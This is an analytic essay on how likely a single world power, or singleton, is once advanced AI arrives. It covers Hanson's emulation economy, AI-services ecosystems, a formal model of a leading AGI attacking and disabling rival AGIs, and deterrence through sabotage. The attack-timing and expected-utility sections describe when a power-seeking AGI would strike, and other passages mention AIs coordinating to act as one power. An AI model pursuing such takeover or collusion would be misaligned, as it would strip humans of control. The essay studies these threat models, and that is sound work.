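Convergence of values could produce a singleton without a treaty or a victory, but only if every agent strong enough to resist ended up with nearly the same goals and they all coordinated well enough to act on them. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky accepts, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, something other than intelligence would have to produce the convergence, perhaps a common origin or deliberate design.

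### The argument by elimination

Conquest, growth, agreement and convergence are separate routes to a singleton, so showing that one is blocked does not refute the hypothesis. Several unlikely routes can together make a singleton likely. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 59 per cent. In reality the chances are connected: if AI research leaks easily, both growth and conquest become harder, and an arms race that helps one power conquer the others probably makes agreement less likely.

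Matolcsi argues that a singleton is likely without predicting how it will form. If one never formed, hostile great powers would have to keep large armies and point missiles at each other forever while developing better and better AIs, even as they spread into space and built superintelligences the size of Jupiter. Either none of them would ever gain a large enough lead to disarm the others, or whoever did would decline to use it every time. Matolcsi does not call this impossible, but he thinks the standoff is much more likely to end in a war, a treaty or a takeover by a misaligned AI than to last. Each of these could leave a single worldwide monopoly of force. He thinks such a monopoly will probably form within our lifetime, though he is less confident about the date than about the eventual result.

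He hopes that the monopolist would respect countries' sovereignty except over military matters and the development of more powerful AIs, so he would not quite call it a world government. It would still very probably be a singleton, since a power that could disarm every country could presumably also redraw borders.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "hostile", because powers that stay separate do not have to stay enemies. Matolcsi says that if countries stopped AI development completely, they might become so friendly that a war between great powers would be as hard to imagine as one between France and Germany is now. He counts this as a way of reaching unipolarity, but it is not one by the definition used here, because France still has its own nuclear weapons and Germany cannot overrule it. Permanent peace among several powers is therefore another alternative to a singleton that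 he has not ruled out.

A singleton becomes more likely over time if singletons last and multipolar worlds remain at risk of turning into one. Suppose a multipolar world has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a singleton in each century, and no singleton ever breaks up. The chance that one has formed passes 50 per cent after 14 centuries and keeps rising towards certainty. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves every century, perhaps because the powers get better at deterring or trusting each other, the total chance stays below 10 per cent.

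## The case for expecting many powers, and the emulation economy

Robin Hanson expects many powers mainly because useful improvements are usually small, numerous and hard to keep secret. A project can leave everyone else behind only if it finds a large share of the improvements that matter and stops others from copying them. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 10 per cent. Both estimates cover only a sudden takeover by one project, so a singleton could still form more slowly even if Hanson is right.

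### Why one project might not pull away

Engelbart's team was Hanson's main example. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use it.

Hanson also asked what makes the best competitor much better than the second best, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as everyday examples. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if firms can see what their rivals are doing, share technical standards or buy parts from one another. Rivals can also buy shares in each other, so the losers still profit from the winner's success.

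Hanson read history in the same way. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form, and like Yudkowsky, he thought humans pulled so far ahead of other animals because innovations rarely passed between species. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbours could watch and copy them. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, came to dominate much of the world, and Hanson allowed that the first nation with working brain emulations might have similar success. But Britain could never disarm all the other great powers, so a repeat of its success would still leave a multipolar world.

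Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it much harder to learn from one another than firms do. If two AIs with different designs each form a concept of an apple, neither can simply load the other's concept into its own mind. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible varieties, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a common design. Developers who use that design can share improvements, and a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats them.

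Later developments partly support Hanson's view. The leading language models have similar designs and are trained on much of the same public text, so techniques can move between companies fairly easily. But in the same post he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and language models came from something close to that. In his defence, the data were human writing, which contains much of the accumulated knowledge he thought an AI would need.

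By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how much of an AI's ability depends on its architecture, or basic design, and how much on its content, the many small, separate things it has learned. If content matters most, AI developers as a group could progress very quickly without any of them getting far ahead. If architecture matters most, a project that found a series of deep insights might win. Hanson imagined twenty such insights in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness, which would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought this would still be nowhere near enough for a tiny project to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that AI research produces deep insights in such quick succession.

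Hanson kept to this view. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he again called it quite unlikely that one small team could take over the world within a few weeks. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later passage in which he discusses the same scenario.

A commenter there raised a better objection than the one about twenty insights. Suppose the best publicly known AIs are about as clever as chimpanzees, and one group secretly takes the next step to human level. If that step is small, one group could manage it alone, and the consequences would still be enormous. Hanson later told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change of architecture. This supports his view that progress comes in small pieces, but it also gives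 the commenter some support, because it implies that a few modest improvements were enough to put humans in charge of chimpanzees. Hanson also said he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that had made a large difference to performance.

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Hanson's models are full of "little black boxes" that behave like people but are cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to ask what happens when somebody makes those minds faster or bigger, or redesigns them. He pointed out that extra people do not make up for lost time, since a team of 100 can achieve things in a century that a team of 10,000 could not achieve in a single year. His objection is a serious problem for a forecast about AI in general, but less of one for a forecast about copies of human brains, which would behave like people in most of the ways that matter to an economist.

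### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of a world with many powers. An em is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Hanson assumes that engineers can scan brains, copy the resulting ems and run them at different speeds, but understand brains only well enough to make a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level ability when the first ems arrive, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, partly to simplify the analysis.

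Ems change the supply of labour. A skilled human takes decades to raise and train, but a skilled em can be copied as soon as there is a spare computer to run the copy. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For the past few centuries output has grown faster than population in much of the world, and wages there have risen far above subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed Hanson's book for Econlib, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over that period, but thinks it applies once we can copy minds like software.

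For example, suppose that checking contracts pays *w* dollars an hour, and that running one em for an hour costs *c* dollars, which covers computer rental, electricity and cooling. Customers pay for the most valuable checks first, so the wage falls as the number of workers, *n*, rises. If *w* = 50 − *n*/1,000, the wage with 10,000 human workers is $40.

Now let *c* be $2. Anyone who runs one more em on this task can make $38 an hour, so people add copies. Each new copy lowers the wage slightly, but adding another is profitable while *w* is above *c*. People stop at 48,000 workers, where 50 − *n*/1,000 = 2.

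| Who does the work | Workers | Hourly wage | Total hourly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans only | 10,000 | $40 | $400,000 |
| Competing ems that cost $2 an hour to run | 48,000 | $2 | $96,000 |
| Competing ems that cost $1 an hour to run | 49,000 | $1 | $49,000 |
| Ems from a single source that limits copying ($2 an hour to run) | 24,000 | $26 | $624,000 |

When computers get cheaper, the ems' wage falls along with their running cost, so customers get the saving and the ems are no better off. A human who wanted to keep this job would have to live on the same $2 an hour.

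The last row of the table shows what could prevent the fall in wages. If all the ems able to check contracts were copies of one person and agreed to limit their numbers, they would earn the most by stopping at 24,000. But a second group could then offer the same work for $25 and still make $23 an hour, so the agreement would hold only if every capable group joined it. Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to make copies and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

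He expects this competition to be strong enough to keep almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks. In the example, almost all wages would then be at most about $8. This still leaves a wide range, and a blog review, *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether wages would end up 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. An em earning 50 per cent above subsistence could spend a third of its income on things other than staying alive, while one earning 1 per cent above it could hardly afford a day off.

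Governments could keep wages higher by restricting copying. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and extensive surveillance, since any city that allowed unlimited copies could undercut the rest. A singleton could impose such a limit much more easily, as it could Bostrom's tax on minds that never spend anything on hobbies. The wage argument therefore depends partly on assuming many powers.

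Copying would also remove most of the extra pay that talented people receive, because employers would have no reason to pay much more for the best lawyer than for a janitor if both were equally easy to copy. Employers today hire fewer lawyers than they would if lawyers cost as little as janitors, so Hanson expects them to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors in an emulation economy. Wages would still vary to cover the cost of training.

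### Speed, clans and cities

An em that thinks at 1,000 times human speed needs about 1,000 times as much computing power as one that thinks at human speed. It costs about 1,000 times as much per day, but each hour of thinking it experiences costs roughly the same as an hour experienced by the slower em. Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it. An employer in a hurry can therefore get a job done sooner without paying much more. Managers and programmers would run fast, while a retired em could run very slowly for almost nothing. At the typical speed, 1,000 times that of a human, an em would experience a year in less than nine hours.

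Copying affects who gets the work as well as what it pays. The best human lawyer can take only so many clients, so the second best still finds plenty of work. The best em lawyer can be copied to serve every client, if there are enough computers, so even a slight advantage can win most of the market. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, a clan being all the copies of one original human. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

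Members of a clan would trust each other more than family members or identical twins do now. Hanson expects clans to borrow money, negotiate wages and accept legal responsibility as units. Some writers think a clan might become a superorganism that could unify the world.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, would do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day. The spur does its task, often in about an hour of its own time, then retires or ends. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the original learns nothing from the spur's work. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon rather than as a death.

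Fast ems have a strong reason to live close together. If a human takes about a tenth of a second to react, an em running 1,000 times as fast reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time, light can travel 15 kilometres and back, and Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the distance for comfortable meetings in virtual reality at this speed. Ems who work together would crowd into a few very dense, hot city-states, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume.

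These city-states are the most likely top-level powers in Hanson's world. He thinks strong central rule would be easier to sustain there than it is now, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put copies of itself in positions of trust. He also expects big cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. The wage argument doesn't show that the cities would be evenly matched or that the largest could not conquer the others.

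### Growth, and who gets the money

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. One of his estimates comes from how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods. Today's economy grows much more slowly than that, partly because workers take so long to produce. In an em economy, factories can make workers as quickly as they make other machines, because a worker is a computer with a copied mind on it.

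His other estimate comes from history. He sees sudden jumps to faster growth with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolates to the next one. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that this pattern would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected that a pattern is a poor guide when its causes change, and four jumps are few to extrapolate from. The estimate based on factories is better, but it depends on mines, power stations and chip plants expanding at the same speed, since a shortage of any one of them would slow everything else.

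Hanson's baseline is that the economy doubles at least once a month, compared with about once every 15 years today, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. At one doubling a month, the economy would be about 17 million times larger after two years. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, though a typical em could experience one or two thousand years in that time.

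He expects wages to make up a larger share of the world's income than they do now, because there are a great many ems and they do nearly all the work, even though each earns very little. But an em that earns $2 and spends $2 on running costs passes its whole wage to the people who supply its hardware and power. If suitable computers are scarce, their owners do even better. With only 20,000 such computers in the contract-checking example, the wage would be $30, and ems competing for computers would push the total cost of running one up to nearly $30 as well. The owners would collect most of the extra $28.

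Humans with investments could become extremely rich. If $1,000 grew as fast as an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4 million after a year. Hanson says that all humans would quickly have to retire but that they would be rich collectively. Even so, someone who started with nothing and could only work would still have nothing after a year, and would depend on taxes, charity or relatives. Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, estimates that only about 2 per cent of the book concerns the lives of biological humans, so it offers little help with this problem.

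Carl Shulman, a guest in the 2008 debate, doubted that even the rich would be safe. People usually have a selfish reason to spare an outside group, since they can trade with it or tax it. That reason disappears if the group's labour is worth less than its food and its land has better uses. Shulman also pointed out that most genocides of the past hundred years involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority, and humans would be such a minority. Hanson replied that ems would need secure property and reliable courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would endanger both if they robbed humans.

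Hanson's reply is plausible if ems cannot easily separate their own rights from ours. But many societies, including slave-owning ones, have protected one group's property while taking another's, and their courts did not collapse as a result. A lot therefore depends on how ems divide into factions and whether humans have a place in any of them.

### Would these lives be worth living?

Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence* describes much the same economy but is far less optimistic. He compares human workers to horses, which lost most of their jobs to tractors and cars. People who own capital might live very well, while those who own none could no longer earn enough to eat. An employer of ems might save one in a rested and eager state, run a copy until it tires, delete that copy, and start another from the saved version. Bostrom does not think we can count on the most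 productive state of mind being a happy one.

Bostrom also worried that continued competition could lead minds to replace parts of themselves with specialised software that did the same job more cheaply, until nothing conscious remained. He calls the result a "Disneyland without children", a world of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them.

Hanson thinks ems could be poor and busy and still have good lives. They might work 12 hours of their own time a day, but poverty for them would not involve hunger, pain, sickness or dirt. They would spend their leisure in beautiful and comfortable virtual worlds, which need little computing power compared with an em's mind. He also expects them to be about as exceptionally capable as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and to be glad that they exist. In his preferred version of the scenario, people would authorise copies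 only when they expected those copies to have lives worth living.

He adds that wages near subsistence were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and still are for about a billion people. Caplan replied in a second post for Econlib (2016) that this would hardly comfort a middle-class parent who learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage. Caplan is right that the comparison is a poor way to reassure anybody, but it is a fair argument against the assumption that poverty makes a life worthless, since very few of us would say that about nearly all our ancestors.

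The condition about authorising copies is more doubtful. An em that refuses to make copies for miserable work can protect only its own clan, because an employer needs just one capable original who agrees. Over time the ems who agree most readily would become the most numerous, and their standards for a life worth living might be very low. Legal ownership matters less than one might expect. When an em's wage barely covers its running costs, a slave owner makes almost no profit from it. Hanson thinks this would remove most of the incentive for slavery, but an owner could still treat a slave terribly.

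Hanson's answer deals well with poverty but not with the loss of consciousness. His assumptions rule that danger out for a while, because engineers in his world cannot take a mind apart and replace its pieces, and Bostrom's worst case begins once they can. The reviewer who asked about the exact level of wages also thought the book too conservative to cover later eras, when minds stranger than ems might dominate. Hanson could therefore be right about the first year or two and Bostrom about what comes after.

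### AI systems in place of emulations

Brain emulation now looks unlikely to arrive first, since AI systems already do a wide range of intellectual work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Millidge expects AI systems rather than emulations to populate his polytheistic world, though he thinks the difference may not matter in the end, because AIs might copy themselves until they used all the energy available on Earth, in the solar system or in the galaxy. He leans towards expecting many powers, mainly because the race between developers is close and the returns on self-improvement look modest, and partly because weaker AIs could form coalitions against a leader.

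The wage argument readily applies to AI systems too, since they also run on rented hardware and their owners can add copies for as long as a task pays more than it costs. But ems and other AIs may differ more than Caplan expected. He thought the differences would be modest in practice because employers would choose the most robot-like humans to scan. An em still comes with a human childhood, friends and a dislike of being deleted, and Hanson relies on such things when he predicts that ems will marry and be religious. An AI system may have none of them. Developers can also redesign AI systems, so the assumption that ruled out Bostrom's worst case in Hanson's scenario no longer holds.

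Millidge adds that AIs could exchange parts of their minds, such as learned weights, roughly as bacteria pass genes to one another. This goes further than the shared standards Hanson predicted in 2008. If the exchange were easy, a new ability might spread through the whole population before its inventor could profit much from it. Such exchange might also make the AIs more alike, so that one flaw affected most of them at once.

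AGI might not consist of individual minds as broad as a human's. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a proposal called Comprehensive AI Services, in which each system performs a particular task, such as translating documents or designing proteins, with a fixed amount of time and resources. Some services would build new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything that people do, and could speed up AI research, without any single system being a superintelligent agent. The post gives an early example, Stanford's Virtual Lab, where one AI agent coordinates others that use specialised scientific programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

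A population of agents would need ways to make deals. The same post suggests that personal AIs could search for trading partners on their owners' behalf, negotiate terms and check that the other side had kept to them. AIs might also be able to read each other's code and verify in advance whether the other side will cheat, which human negotiators cannot do. They could then cooperate in cases where two people would not dare to. Small programs would be easier to verify this way than large neural networks, whose behaviour is very hard to predict even with all the weights.

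Such an ecosystem need not have many owners. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. He considers this somewhat like the common belief that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world. Neither has happened so far. But a leading AI model costs an enormous amount to develop and very little to copy, which favours concentration because the company that owns the best model could supply most of the market.

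That company would be like the single source in the table. It could run 24,000 copies instead of the 48,000 that competition would produce, and charge $26 an hour for work that cost it $2. A rival with a model almost as good would force the price down, and several such rivals would force it close to $2. A rival with a much worse model would have little effect. Thousands of AI services could therefore be for sale, with agents negotiating every contract, while nearly all the profit and control went to the owner of the one model most of them ran on.

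## Can the first to arrive disable its rivals?

A project with only a small lead could still become the only power if it disabled its rivals before they could protect themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between attack and defence. They want to find ways to make a multipolar outcome more likely, because they think it would be safer for humanity. The paper seems to have remained a draft, since the Center for AI Safety's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists no journal for it but does list where another of the pair's papers appeared.

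### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AGIs, both of which want power. The first to arrive attacks the other as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing a defence as soon as it can. Four lengths of time describe the race:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to attack or defend.
- **Lag time (LT)** is the interval between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
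- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and complete a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and does nothing to one that has. If we start the clock when the first AGI's takeoff begins, its attack comes at TT + AT. The second AGI starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AGI becomes the only power if

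TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out and leaves

AT < LT + DT.

A one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff therefore give the same result if the other three durations stay the same. This depends on both AGIs having the same takeoff time. If the second took longer, perhaps because its makers spent more time on alignment, the difference would count as extra lag.

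Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. He imagined a project that needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with most of the progress in the last three months. If it has a six-month lead, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast part, and Bostrom thought this would give it a DSA. The shape of the takeoff makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, because an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is finished, not on how capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open which approach is more realistic.

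A rival that defends as quickly as the leader attacks still loses, because it starts later. Suppose attack and defence each take ten days, and the rival finishes its takeoff five days after the leader. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the leader attacks on day 10 and the rival's defence is ready on day 15. To survive, the rival would have to complete its defence in under five days. If the lag were longer than ten days, even an instant defence would come too late.

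### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each duration as a normally distributed random variable, with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). They work out two cases. The units below could be days.

| | Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of one power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | nearly 1 |
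| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.003 |

To calculate the second probability, let *X* = LT + DT − AT. The leader wins if *X* is above zero. The mean of *X* is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three durations are independent, their variances add, even though AT is subtracted, so *X* has a variance of 3² + 1² + 3² = 19 and a standard deviation of √19 ≈ 4.36. The leader wins only if *X* is more than 12/4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003. In the first case, *X* has a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader is practically certain to win.

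The second result is so small partly because the example assumes we know the durations quite precisely. Doubling all three standard deviations would raise the leader's chance from 0.3 per cent to about 8 per cent. Someone who can't say whether an attack would take a week or a year should expect a much less clear-cut answer.

There is also a cruder method that needs only the order of the three durations. The leader always wins if attack time is shorter than defence time, or shorter than lag time. Suppose you expect the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest these probabilities for someone with that view:

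| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The probabilities of the four certain wins add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because the leader can also win some of the remaining cases. For example, if the attack takes ten days, the lag is six and the defence takes five, the attack takes longest but still comes a day before the defence is ready. The 0.92 figure illustrates what follows from a particular set of beliefs, and nobody has estimated it from data.

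### Is attack faster than defence?

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend successfully. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that defence would take longer than attack. They base this on cybersecurity, where an attacker needs to find only one security hole that the defender has missed.

The advantage can shift from attacker to defender as both sides search harder for security holes. Suppose a system has 100 holes, all equally hard to find. If each side finds one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the defender has not fixed the one the attacker found. If the attacker finds ten and the defender finds 90, the defender has about a one in three chance of having fixed all ten. If both find all 100, the defender is safe. AI that makes the search much easier for everybody could therefore help attackers at first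 and defenders later.

Defenders also have to get their fixes onto every machine. According to an October 2026 report listed on *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an AI model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. An AGI project could presumably update its own computers faster than the public updates theirs, but it would still depend on power stations and suppliers it does not control.

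Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers give their AGIs a head start by finding and fixing vulnerabilities before takeoff. They also suggest limiting the resources AGIs can use. Slowing attack and defence equally helps the rival because the lag stays the same. If an attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins because the rival is not safe until 101. If scarcer resources make attack and defence both take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 and the rival is safe after 51 + 75 = 126.

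Even if AI speeds up attack and defence equally, it makes any given lag matter more. In the second numerical case above, with average durations, the attack takes 30 days and the rival is safe after 18. If both attack and defence were ten times as fast, the attack would take three days and the rival would need 15.3, so the leader would win.

### Letting the AIs choose

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it decide by expected utility. If *p* is its probability of winning, it attacks when

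*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking.

Suppose the leader values winning at 100 and coexistence at 60. If it values a failed attack at 50, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If a failed attack is worth nothing, perhaps because the rival retaliates, the chance has to be above 60 per cent. So one way to prevent an attack is to make failure worse for the attacker, for example through trade that it would lose. Another is to build AGIs that care much less about the distant future, since they would gain less from ruling forever. The rival will almost always defend itself, because being disabled is so much worse than wasting some effort on defence.

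The next version lets each AGI attack, defend or do neither. Because the second AGI starts late, it can beat a defending leader only if AT + LT < DT. Preparing an attack also leaves it undefended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the second AGI to defend and the leader to attack, much as before. They think the leader has little to lose, since a failed attack and a successful defence both leave it facing a hostile rival. That claim is hard to accept if the rival has nuclear weapons, because a failed attack could provoke retaliation that defending would have avoided.

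An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has better reasons to defend than to attack. If it is behind, its attack would probably fail, and it would be unprotected when the leader attacked.

Adding AGIs makes it harder for any one of them to become the only power, because it has to defeat all the others. An AGI with a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of ten rivals would have only about a 35 per cent chance of defeating all ten, if the chances were independent. It would also have to divide its resources among ten attacks. But if the rivals ran on similar software, a single weakness might let it disable them all, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety among AGIs. They are less sure about increasing the number of AGI projects, since that would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AGIs.

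### Bargains, second attempts and luck

The biggest omission is bargaining. War damages both sides, so both could usually gain by agreeing to the likely result without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission with the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states go to war anyway. States may have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. For example, if the second AGI gave up half its computers in exchange for peace, it would be weaker and the leader could attack it more easily.

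This argument is weaker if AIs can make binding commitments. One commenter on *The Polarity Problem* suggested that AIs might make agreements they cannot break, and then act together like a single power. Goldstein uses a bargaining model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, but applies it to conflict between AIs and people.

The model also allows only one round and assumes that a completed defence works against every later attack. In reality a leader might try again. If it had a 20 per cent chance of success each month and suffered nothing when it failed, it would have about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding within a year. But its rival could learn from each attempt or strike back.

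Finally, luck plays no part in the model. Economists who study conflict often use a contest success function, which turns each side's resources into a probability of winning. In one version that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, the leader wins with probability *C*₁ᵐ/(*C*₁ᵐ + *C*₂ᵐ), where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival spend on the conflict. The larger *m* is, the more an advantage in computing power counts. A leader with twice its rival's computing power has a 67 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 94 per cent chance if *m* is 4. Under this function, the speed of takeoff matters again, because fast growth before the fight can widen the gap in resources.

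People disagree about whether a more realistic model would favour the leader. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose in war. It also warns that the first military AGIs might have blind spots an enemy could exploit. The commenter who raised bargaining expected a more realistic model to favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in many more ways than a single attack. Both could be right, since a cyberattack on another AI company leaves much less to chance than a war between countries.

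### How far ahead are the leaders?

We can measure how quickly today's AI developers catch up with each other, though not yet the lag between AGIs. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model has led it for much more than three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. These figures are only a rough guide to the distance between companies, because a model can also lose the lead to a newer one from the same company.

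Another measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of about four months from January to May 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well in tests of cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

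| What is behind what | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, overall, 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

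These estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. A later British and American evaluation, covered in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found that even a record-setting open-weight model was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

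Release dates are an unreliable measure of which project is ahead, because companies can keep finished models secret. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and keeps it secret until July, while another finishes an equally good one in May and releases it at once. The second company would appear to be two months ahead when it was four months behind. The gap between open and closed models is also a poor measure of the gap between the two best closed projects, which could be much smaller. And a rival that stole the leader's weights could catch up as soon as it had copied them and found enough computers.

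Even if the next AGI were seven weeks behind, the leader's success would depend on how long an attack takes. A leader that could attack in six weeks would win against any defence, because its rival would still be in takeoff. A leader that needed a year would fail unless its rival took more than about ten months to defend itself. So a lead that looks tiny to investors could be more than enough for a quick cyberattack but far too short for a military build-up.

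### Disabling a nuclear power

It might be possible to disable a rival AI company just by damaging its computers, but a nuclear power could still retaliate after losing all its AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes the required capability as disabling other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. The effects would also have to last, because blocking a country's missiles for an hour would not be enough unless the attacker could disarm it in that time.

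An attacker that must disable every missile has very little room for error. If a country has 100 missiles and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one independently, its chance of disabling them all is only about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each missile. An attack on the command system could in principle disable many missiles together, but *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that countries can thoroughly isolate these systems from outside networks. The institute thinks that even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the other side realised what was happening and intervened.

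A leader might instead build defences good enough to stop the missiles after launch. That would probably require factories and a lot of visible construction, and could take years. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, if a rival is seven months behind and needs three months to respond, any attack that takes longer than ten months to prepare fails. But the model was designed with cyber conflict in mind, and it fits this case badly because a nuclear power has its deterrent before the AGI race begins. The leader therefore has to break an existing defence rather than attack before one is finished.

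*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that ordinary deterrence would not restrain an AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. A first strike becomes attractive when the prize is worth more than

*V*\* = [(1 − π)*D* + *I*]/π.

If π is 90 per cent, *D* is 900 and we ignore *I*, the prize has to be worth at least 100. Doubling *D* doubles the required prize, so the prospect of terrible retaliation discourages a first strike. In the paper's AGI race, the required prize does not depend on the size of the disaster, because if the leader's AGI escapes control, the countries that waited are ruined too. Waiting therefore makes no country safer.

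The argument assumes that a country with a well-controlled AGI would dominate its rivals in every domain, leaving them no credible second strike. IAPS doubts this assumption. Waiting could also make everyone safer if it persuaded other countries to wait, and a model in which the race continues regardless cannot account for that effect.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can act before the leader has finished. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by covertly interfering with its training runs and go as far as bombing its datacentres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The paper recommends that states make the steps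 of escalation clear in advance and build datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

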